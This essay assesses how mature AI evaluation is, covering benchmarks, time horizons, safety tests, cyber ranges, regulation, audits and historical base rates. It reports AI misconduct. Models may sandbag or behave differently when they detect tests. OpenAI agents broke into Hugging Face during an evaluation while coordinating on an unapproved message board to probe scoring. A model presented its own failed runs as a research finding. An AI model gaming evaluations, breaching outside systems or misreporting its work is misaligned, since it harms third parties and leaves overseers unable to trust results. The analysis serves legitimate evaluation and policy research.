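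Over most of the range of task lengths, tasks that took people longer were also harder for AI, but between 2 and 30 minutes, length made almost no difference. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best current models passed that range long ago, so correcting for this mostly affects older ones. But there could be another such range among much longer tasks, where a small improvement would look like a large one.

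Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts add less information than they seem to, so running one task eight times is a poor substitute for running eight tasks. If attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a given task should all have the same result about 60% of the time, but this happened 83% of the time.

Psychologists also test reliability, which means how consistent the results are when someone repeats a test. METR did something close to this when it moved the same tasks from its own testing software to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute:

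| Model | Horizon with the old software | Horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The differences are well inside the error bars, which is encouraging. But METR ran both versions with the same tasks and the same human times. Having another laboratory repeat the measurement with its own tasks and professionals would be a much tougher check.

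Epoch AI uses item response theory on a larger scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, even though few models have been run on all of them. The score has no natural unit, so a score of 166 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, whereas a manager can understand a two-hour time horizon on its own.

One number can also hide differences between abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee, of Epoch AI, gives GPT-6 Astra an index score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164.

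These two well-known measures are ahead of common practice, since Bean and colleagues found that most benchmarks come without uncertainty estimates. Researchers are starting to borrow more from psychology. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two standard checks to 56 benchmarks: convergent validity, meaning that tests of the same ability agree, and discriminant validity, meaning that tests of different abilities don't simply produce the same ranking.

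### High scores and real work

Bean and colleagues did their review to find out whether benchmarks measure what their designers say they do. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and the experts kept 445. The language model's choices matched human ones well but not perfectly on 50 papers, so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks.

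Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has many meanings. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth required answers in a specific format, so a correct answer could lose the mark because of its layout. Bean and colleagues recommend testing skills like formatting separately, which takes little effort and would show how much of a low score they explain.

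The review ends before the time horizon appeared, but there are similar doubts about that measure. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. At those ratios, a model with a 12-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes on the screen-based ones. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they come with complete instructions and need no knowledge of earlier conversations or of a company's existing code.

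Epoch AI tested models on its own work to see how much this matters. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Graders checked the output against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

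That doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the job, because a person still has to find and fix the faults. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, a mistake serious enough that the work would have to be redone.

In October, the leading models had close scores on Epoch's index and equal scores on real work from Epoch, so the index was a fair guide. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that their successors a month later roughly tied on the index, but that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the real work than GPT-6.2 Astra, which stayed at 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Epoch is only one employer, with unusual work and few tasks, so the gap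 might well be smaller or larger elsewhere. Even so, a company that chose between these two models by their index scores would have missed a large difference.

Evidence from inside AI companies also suggests that benchmark-based horizons overstate what models can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared these horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to estimate the horizons from scores on Epoch's index, so part of the gap could come from that conversion. The companies also chose their own tasks and methods. But a factor of 33 is too large to ignore, and METR's warnings about tidy tasks would lead one to expect a gap in this direction.

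### Moritz Hardt and the case for repair

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine, he thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults.

One plausible reason is that researchers mainly needed to know which of two methods was better. A flawed test can often show that, much as a badly marked ruler can still show which of two planks is longer. Regulators need the equivalent of the plank's actual length, which requires an accurately marked ruler. Benchmarks could therefore have served researchers well for decades without being accurate enough for regulators.

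The reference preparation for insulin offers some support for Hardt's optimism, because it gave laboratories consistent results even though rabbits responded erratically. AI researchers can create a similar fixed point by running old models on new tests. METR tried this when it changed its tasks in January 2026, but it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. METR can't store such models the way a laboratory could store dried insulin, because only their makers can run them. Companies could fix this by keeping a few old models available to testers.

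A reference model would make scores comparable across tests, but it wouldn't show that the scores predict real work. To show that, someone has to keep comparing the scores with results on the job, as Epoch has begun to do.

### Dating the milestones

This section tracks the development of ways to measure the length and difficulty of tasks that AI models can complete. The table counts time from late 2022, when ChatGPT brought language models to the general public.

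| Milestone | Date | Years after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First agreed measure: METR introduces the time horizon | 2025 | 3 |
| Reproducible standard method | Not reached | |
| Binding use by a regulator | Not reached | |
| Proof that the measure predicts outcomes | Not reached | |

This case is censored, meaning that the lag has not ended, and by 2026 it was at least four years. The first date is debatable, since researchers reported benchmark scores long before 2022 and still report many kinds. The time horizon is arguably closer to being an agreed measure, because OpenAI and Google now publish horizons for their own work.

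The second milestone involves a trade-off. METR publishes its analysis code and results but keeps about 85% of the January tasks private so that companies can't train models on them. This also prevents other laboratories from repeating the whole measurement.

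## Safety tests for AI and the rules that rely on them

One success can settle a capability test, such as a test of whether a model can break into a particular computer network. A safety test has to support a claim that something won't happen, such as that a model won't help with a crime or that nobody can talk it into helping. The model may refuse a thousand test requests and still comply when the next user words the request differently.

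Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Suppose each new wording has an independent 5% chance of getting past a refusal. A tester who tries each request once will report a 95% refusal rate, but a user who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting help (1 − 0.95²⁰). The second figure is more relevant to the risk from determined criminals.

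### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, or act more honestly than it would in ordinary use. Either would make it look safer than it is. It could instead look less safe than it is if it misbehaves because it has worked out that a simulation has no consequences.

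*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. It used 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models doing real work for users. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

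A model that flags 80% of tests as tests, and wrongly flags 20% of real conversations, would score about 0.88. Suppose it never misbehaves in conversations it flags as tests, and misbehaves in 1% of the rest. It would then misbehave in 0.2% of tests and 0.8% of real conversations, so the tests would understate its real rate of misbehavior fourfold. With a score of 0.76, the understatement would be about twofold.

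That calculation assumes the model behaves differently when it judges that it is being tested, which Li and colleagues did not measure. They also asked each model directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Their scores also depend on the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, and the choice of model that produced the real conversations accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed.

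Evidence on behaviour is weaker and more mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of those where it did not. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obvious hazard could both look like a test and be easier to refuse. In one episode the model wrote that it was in a test and that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid despite the hazard, and it then poured the liquid.

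Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it might not change the overall result much. If the model voiced suspicion in a fifth of its episodes, its overall unsafe rate would be 36% instead of 39%. Other researchers have inserted remarks voicing suspicion into the reasoning of eight open models, or deleted them, and found mostly small effects on the answers. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Li and colleagues point to experiments in which directly changing models' internal signals of test awareness shifted their behaviour on safety tests.

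*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. That seems right, since a model can be good at detecting tests without behaving differently when it detects one. A regulator would want an estimate of how much recognizing a particular test changes a model's results, but nobody can routinely provide one yet.

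### Scores that become targets

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser and colleagues argue that tests lose their meaning because people use them. They build on the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they will be assessed start working towards the measure instead of the goal behind it. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that detected emissions tests and made cars run cleaner only during them. An AI model could learn to do something similar in training without anyone designing it to.

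This can happen without cheating. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, each of which fails 5% of safety questions in the long run. It tests each version on 100 questions and releases the one with the best score. There is about a 72% chance that the released version failed two questions or fewer, so its measured failure rate will probably be less than half its true rate.

Gasser and colleagues say this decay is inevitable. They want several measures instead of one overall score, and evaluators with different incentives. They also want every major test to expire unless someone shows that it still works. Expiry dates would be useful, and regulators could adopt them now. But a regulator with ten measures still has to decide whether to allow a model.

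Tests don't inevitably stop working when companies try to pass them. Drug companies have been trying to pass controlled trials for more than fifty years, and those trials still work, because a company can't easily improve the results of a trial that counts deaths without preventing deaths. Surrogates, which measure a stand-in for the outcome, are much easier to game, and most AI safety tests are surrogates. The best protection is probably to check them against what happens after release. But Gasser and colleagues report that the US standards agency NIST found in March 2026 that methods for monitoring AI systems in use were still at an early stage, as was even the vocabulary for describing them.

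### An evaluation that harmed an outsider

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. The agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

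This was mainly a failure of containment. The drugs tested in the heart-rhythm trial killed some patients, but those patients were at least part of the trial, whereas Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's evaluation.

It was also a failure of measurement. Hundreds of agents that share notes are not independent trials, so testers can't apply the zero-failure rule to their results. Agents trying to find out how the scoring works may also behave differently from agents just doing the task. Testers now have to show that their test environment is secure before anyone can trust the scores. Nobody had to do this for Hill's sealed envelopes or the water tank used to test the Comet.

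### How long the UK's simulated networks lasted

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated company networks. Its first network, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. An attacker must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

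A month later, a newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The increase from 3 to 6 successes could easily be luck, but the newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

AISI had already warned in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It built harder networks with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Experts took five months to build it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

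AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved this cyber test in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026) and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

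About eight months therefore passed between the first complete success on AISI's easiest network and perfect scores on its hardest. Zero Energy separates the two Astra models from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved it, but it can't show which Astra model is better. Twelve successes out of twelve support a success rate of at least 78% on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one.

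The result also overstates the danger from the models as sold, because AISI switched off the safeguards meant to stop them from helping with attacks. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it is harmless. AISI found in April that Mythos kept improving up to the limit on how much computing it could use, so a model that fails may succeed with more computing.

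Tests like these are therefore much better at showing that an AI system is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. A government has good reason to act at once if a test finds a danger, but a result that finds none soon goes out of date.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a safety measurement. It makes companies evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk" under standardised protocols (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*). This duty took effect in August 2025. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the amount of computing used is only a rough surrogate for how dangerous a model is.

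The EU's AI Act does not name the protocols for testing models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives some of the detail. Companies that sign it agree to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They must test their models rigorously, in most cases bring in outside evaluators, and report to the EU's AI Office. But each company defines its own levels of acceptable risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a model off the market, though it has no numerical limit to apply.

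For "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, the EU AI Act relies on technical standards that European standards bodies were due to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the requirements for these uses until the standards were ready, or December 2027 at the latest. By contrast, the US Congress required safety tests for new drugs in 1938 without waiting for agreed methods.

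California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Publishing the summary meets that last requirement even if the test results are worrying. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

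New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban. The Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Main demand | Who first decides what risk is acceptable |
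|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code, for general-purpose models | A process that includes measurement | The company, though the Commission can intervene |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | The company |

None of these laws sets a maximum failure rate. Levy and Perl found the same gap in the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which companies largely certify themselves, and in NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

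Disclosure can still help measurement mature. When companies must publish their methods, outsiders can find mistakes in them. Incident reports might eventually show whether poor test results predict harm. The American database of vaccine side effects is useful in much the same way.

### Government institutes and their open questions

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models and develops methods but can't stop a company from releasing a model. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman list questions that CAISI considers open and write that evaluators often don't state precisely what they measured, "much less whether the measurements are valid".

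Keller and colleagues' questions cover most of what regulatory-grade measurement needs. They ask how testers should calculate and report uncertainty, what human performance they should compare a model with, and how much results depend on the wording of a question. The most important question for a regulator is how well tests before release predict a model's behaviour and effects afterwards. Researchers could answer the equivalent question for medicines by following patients. Keller and colleagues ask which reproducible experiments could answer it for AI, such as measuring whether a model helps people carry out realistic laboratory work.

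There has been some practical progress. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), includes 95% confidence intervals for a test of how often models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. NIST also launched a platform that month to grade models on data available nowhere else (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The platform involves the same trade-off as METR's private tasks.

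Government institutes from ten jurisdictions formed an international network in November 2024 and have run joint tests. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network could choose reference models and tests for every member to use, much as the League of Nations adopted a reference standard for insulin. To show that a method is reproducible, members would have to test the same model separately and compare their results before publishing.

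### Auditing the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check leading AI companies' safety claims using confidential information. Its four levels of assurance describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. A higher level doesn't mean that a company is safer, since a top-level audit could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are poor.

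| Level | Typical length | What auditors could detect | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests | Already |
| 2 | Months or more | Cherry-picked results and departures from company policy | 2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment and undisclosed major training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
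| 4 | Continuous | Active attempts to deceive the auditors | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors test a model through an interface like the one customers use, with some extra access, and mostly rely on the company's statements for the rest. They could miss abilities that only a skilled tester can draw out. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one on sale. Level 4 would include surprise inspections and checks on the computer chips. The dates for the top two levels rest on the assumption that large investments would begin soon.

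Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which is a good way to handle products that change every few months.

Audits could certify that a company ran the tests it says it ran and followed its own rules. Like process assurance for software, such an audit wouldn't show how often the product fails. An auditor who had repeated de Havilland's fatigue test on the same toughened cabin section might have got the same falsely reassuring result. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by letting auditors choose their own measures. Who pays the auditor also matters, as it did when steamboat owners paid the boiler inspectors. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties, imposing waiting periods on people who move between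 companies and auditors, and exploring ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company under audit.

### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl propose setting a maximum acceptable failure rate, which audits leave out. A public authority would first set the rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. A developer would then use statistical tests to show that the system stays within the limit. Levy and Perl want the first decision made in public because engineers can't calculate how much risk a society should accept.

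Their example is a camera system that makes a car brake for pedestrians. The tester takes a photograph that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, with glare or scratches on the lens. For each copy, the tester records how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer. If these confidence figures follow a bell curve, the tester can use it to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. The tester repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for error.

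The method's results were within 1% of exact calculations on networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, and it took less than 16 minutes where the exact calculations took hours. But those networks had only 300 artificial neurons. For the braking system, Levy and Perl use aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, and the arithmetic becomes a problem at that limit.

They calculate the margin with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. To be 99% confident that the true average is no more than *t* above the measured one, a tester needs

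*n* = ln(100) / (2*t*²)

photographs. Even if the measured failure rate is zero, the margin can't be larger than the limit itself. A limit of 1% therefore takes about 23,000 photographs, which is practical. A limit of one in a billion takes 2.3 billion billion, or about 73,000 years at a million photographs a second. The zero-failure rule would require only 4.6 billion at this level of confidence, so a better formula would help a great deal. But the tester would still need billions of independent, realistic photographs, and the limit per photograph would have to be even lower, because a camera takes many pictures in an hour.

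The scheme could certify modest failure rates for a narrow system in conditions the authority has defined, such as a braking camera on a wet road. It doesn't cover conditions outside the agreed range or deliberate attacks, such as someone trying to get a chatbot to help with a cyberattack. It is also weaker for language models. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the confidence figures often didn't follow a bell curve. The estimates in one check were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, but the method can't guarantee its estimates without the bell curve.

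The public limit is the more valuable half of the proposal, and a regulator could adopt it with a different statistical method. But the limit would be hard to choose. British officials derived theirs for Concorde from an existing accident rate, and Levy and Perl accept that many new uses of AI have no accident record.

### Dating the milestones

The count in the table starts in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table repeats the result for measuring which tasks models can do and adds a result for measuring whether models are safe.

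| Milestone | What models can do | Whether models are safe |
|---|---|---|
| First agreed measure | 2025 (3 years) | Not reached |
| Reproducible standard method | Not reached | Not reached |
| Binding use by a regulator | Not reached | Not reached |
| Proof that the measure predicts outcomes | Not reached | Not reached |

Both cases are censored, with a lag of at least four years as of December 2026. Safety testing has no equivalent of the time horizon. Researchers report refusal rates, successful attacks and unsafe actions, but they have not agreed on a single quantity to measure or on which requests and attacks to use.

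Binding use is the hardest milestone to judge. For the other technologies, it required a regulator to permit or forbid something because of a test result, and the EU has not said what result would be bad enough to forbid an AI model. If a legal duty to run tests is sufficient, binding use began in August 2025, when the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The starting date is also debatable. Banks, police forces and social media companies were using AI well before 2022, and the lag is already longer if it is counted from those systems.

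## What the historical lags imply as a base rate

Only one of the eight historical cases, insulin, had a mature measurement within ten years of wide use. A reasonable starting estimate is that AI evaluation has about a one-in-eight chance of maturing in the next ten years. Because this estimate rests on so few cases, a different choice of cases or definitions can easily double or halve it.

### Eight lags in one table

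The table runs from the shortest lag to the longest. A plus sign marks a censored case, whose lag was still growing in 2026.

| Measurement | Wide use | First agreed measure | Standard method | Binding use | Proof | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: strength | 1923 | 1923 | 1925 | 1925 | 1923 | 2 |
| Driverless taxis: crash rate | 2020 | 2016 | – | – | – | 6+ |
| Cybersecurity: severity of flaws | 1995 | 2005 | – | 2019 | – | 31+ |
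| Boilers: pressure test | 1816 | 1852 | 1852 | 1852 | 1860 | 44 |
| X-rays: radiation dose | 1896 | 1928 | 1928 | 1957 | 1957 | 61 |
| Medicines: controlled trial | 1900 | 1937 | 1948 | 1970 | 1964 | 70 |
| Software: one failure in a billion hours | 1955 | 1972 | – | – | – | 71+ |
| Aircraft: rate of system failures | 1919 | 1960s | 1982 | 1970 | 1998 | 79 |

Two rows involve a choice. Cyberattack forecasts and severity scores have passed different milestones, but both are unfinished. The software row uses the standard required for aircraft, while the lag for modest claims was about 36 years.

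### Counting a wait that has not ended

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a study ends and some patients are still alive. Dropping those patients would make the disease look deadlier than it is, because they are often the ones who lived longest. In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to keep them in the calculation. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) explains it with worked examples.

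Each time a case finishes, the researcher calculates the share of waiting cases that did not finish. If *n* cases were waiting and *d* of them finished, this share is 1 − *d*/*n*. The researcher then multiplies it by the shares from all earlier steps. An unfinished case counts as waiting up to its present age and then drops out.

| Years since wide use | Cases waiting | Cases finishing | Share still unfinished |
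|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 44 | 5 | 1 | 87.5% × 4/5 = 70% |
| 61 | 4 | 1 | 70% × 3/4 = 52.5% |
| 70 | 3 | 1 | 52.5% × 2/3 = 35% |
| 79 | 1 | 1 | 35% × 0 = 0% |

Driverless taxis and cybersecurity drop out between the first two rows, and software between the last two. The median lag is 70 years, the point at which the share falls below half.

Leaving out the three unfinished cases gives a median lag of 61 years and implies that 40% of measurements mature within fifty years, when the full calculation gives 30%. Treating the unfinished cases as if they ended in 2026 is worse, and gives a median of 52.5 years. Leaving out unfinished cases causes the largest error for recent technologies. If a technology came into use after 1990, any lag that finished by 2026 lasted at most 36 years, so the finished cases would show short lags even if lags were typically much longer.

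Eight cases are too few to estimate these figures precisely. The 30% estimate has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and the end of the curve is even less certain. The curve reaches zero at 79 years only because aircraft were the last case left to count. Some kinds of measurement may never mature. For example, engineers may never be able to show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

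The method also assumes that an unfinished case has the same prospects as other cases that were still unfinished at that age. That is doubtful here because all three unfinished cases involve software and all five finished ones involve physical technologies. AI is software, so the 70-year median may be too short for it.

Another assumption is that early and late cases have the same prospects. Apart from insulin, the finished lags grew with each later starting date: 44 years from 1816, 61 from 1896, 70 from 1900 and 79 from 1919. This doesn't show that testers became slower, because regulators also came to ask for more. A steamboat boiler had to survive one test at one and a half times its working pressure, which is far easier to check than a failure rate of one in a billion. But the trend gives no evidence that testers became faster, even though the later ones had modern statistics and computers.

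### From eight cases to a probability

None of the four main cases (medicines, aircraft, software and cybersecurity) matured within ten years. It would be rash to conclude that the chance is zero. A formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoids this. If *k* of *n* past cases succeeded, the chance that the next one will is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

For the four main cases this gives 1/6, or 17%.

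Adding the other four cases raises the estimate to 22%. Driverless taxis can't count yet because they have only six years of history. Measurement matured in time in one of the remaining seven cases, so the formula gives 2/9. The whole increase comes from insulin, which is in the sample because its measurement matured quickly. Without insulin, none of the six cases succeeded, and the estimate falls to 1/8, or 12.5%.

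*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the formula usually overestimates the chance of something that has never happened. With no past cases, the formula gives 1/2, but few people who had looked at how testing develops would start from an even chance of maturity within ten years. The essay's remedy is to add imaginary failures until the starting figure is sensible. Adding eight lowers the starting figure to 10%, and including the four main cases then lowers it to 1/14, or about 7%.

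Open Philanthropy found severe problems with using Laplace's rule to forecast artificial general intelligence, and replaced the rule's starting assumption with one based on common sense and comparable past cases. This fix is harder to apply to measurement, because the obvious way to choose a sensible starting assumption is to look at past technologies, and the count already includes them.

### The four years already gone

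The figures so far apply to a technology that is just coming into use. AI has been in wide use for four years, so its lag can no longer be as short as insulin's two years. The useful comparison is with the six cases where measurement was still immature after four years and that have at least ten more years of history. Measurement did not mature in any of them during those ten years, so Laplace's formula again gives a probability of 1/8, this time for AI evaluation maturing by the end of 2036.

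Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, offer a different calculation, which works with elapsed time instead of a count of cases. If *S* events happened in *T* years, the chance of no event in the next *t* years is

(1 + *t*/*T*)^−(*S* + 1).

The waits for mature measurement across the eight technologies total 364 years, and five of those waits ended. The formula gives a probability of (1 + 10/364)^−6, or 85%, that measurement will not mature in the next ten years, and so a 15% chance that it will. This crudely assumes that maturity is equally likely in every year, but the result is close to one in eight.

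The same formula gives a very different answer if the forecaster ignores the other technologies. AI evaluation has gone four years without maturing, so the chance that it goes another ten is 1/(1 + 10/4), or 29%, and the chance that it matures in that time is 71%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does badly when the observation period is short and earlier knowledge points to a long wait. The six slow historical cases fit that warning. Four years in, the formula would have given each a 71% chance of maturing within ten years, so about four of them should have matured by then, but none did.

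Counting AI's wide use from 2012, when the deep learning boom began, lowers the 71% to 42%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends averaging over several plausible starting dates, which here gives about 56%. This average doesn't help much, because both figures ignore the best evidence. The one-in-eight estimate stays the same with the 2012 start, because none of the six cases finished between their fourteenth and twenty-fourth years either.

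### Changing the dates and the definition

The starting dates of the historical cases are also debatable, as is the requirement that a measure be proven to predict outcomes. The next table shows the median lag and the ten-year chance under several alternatives. The chances are for a technology just coming into use and exclude driverless taxis.

| What changes | Median lag | Matured within ten years | Laplace's formula |
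|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 years | 1 of 7 | 22% |
| Software needs only modest reliability | 61 years | 1 of 7 | 22% |
| Medicines start in 1936 and aircraft in 1952 | 46 years | 1 of 7 | 22% |
| A reproducible test with legal force is enough | 63 years | 1 of 7 | 22% |
| Any official safety check is enough, valid or not | 22 years | 3 of 7 | 44% |

Using later starting dates shortens the median lag by 24 years but doesn't change the chance of measurement maturing within ten years, because it doesn't bring any lag below ten years. The disputed dates therefore matter less for a forecast about AI over the next decade than for one over fifty years.

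The last row uses a weak definition of maturity, which counts the first American aircraft certificates and the Orange Book's security grades. AI evaluation already meets it, because the European Union has required safety evaluations of some AI models since August 2025. Two people could therefore agree on every date and still disagree about whether AI evaluation is decades from maturity or already mature. A compulsory check can give false reassurance, as the diesel emissions tests did, so the weak definition is a poor guide to how far to trust a result.

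### Which cases belong in the sample

A forecaster also has to decide which past cases resemble AI. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and no formula solves it.

| Reference class | Matured within ten years | Laplace's formula |
|---|---|---|
| The four main cases | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| All seven cases with ten years of history | 1 of 7 | 22% |
| Physical technologies | 1 of 5 | 29% |
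| Software and cybersecurity | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Insulin alone | 1 of 1 | 67% |

Software and cybersecurity are probably the fields most similar to AI, and measurement in both is still immature after decades. Yet the formula gives them a higher figure than the four main cases, because with only two cases it stays closer to its starting value of 50%. A narrower reference class can therefore give a worse estimate even when it is more relevant.

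Counting technologies may also be the wrong approach, since each technology needs many measurements. Fatigue tests for jet cabins took four years to mature. Adding them to the seven cases gives two successes out of eight and raises the chance to 30%. Many other narrow measurements must have matured quickly, but nobody has a complete list.

Selection skews the historical record toward slow cases. When a danger is easy to measure, engineers write a standard, people stop arguing, and historians have little to write about. Suppose 60 of 100 technologies had good safety measurements within ten years, and historians wrote about three of those and 20 of the other 40. Only 13% of the recorded cases would be quick, although the true share was 60%.

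Authors who want lessons for AI can worsen selection bias by choosing cases that went badly. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) compares SB 1047, a vetoed California AI bill, with past regulation that failed to prevent harm or had bad side effects, and recommends technical expertise and adaptable rules. Studying failures can help identify mistakes to avoid, but a sample of failures can't show how often regulation fails.

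Selection bias matters less for AI now than it would have in 2022. AI is past its fourth year, so a measurement that matured in a year or two and left no history is no longer a model for it. Only missing cases that took between four and fourteen years would change the forecast. If three of these were added to the six slow cases, the estimate would rise from 1/8 to 4/11, or 36%. Such cases may well exist, so the true base rate is more likely to be above one in eight than the raw sample suggests.

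### What earlier comparisons counted

Few people have tried to measure these lags. *Regulatory lags for new technology [2013 notes]* found very little data on how long laws take to follow inventions, since most research dealt with industries that were already heavily regulated. One of its examples is telephone hacking, which became possible in the mid-1960s, about twenty years before the American laws against computer hacking.

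The notes count the years until a law, but a law may come long before sound measurement, as it did for aircraft. A reader's comment on the notes puts the lag for aviation at 17 to 23 years, from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 to the first national regulations.

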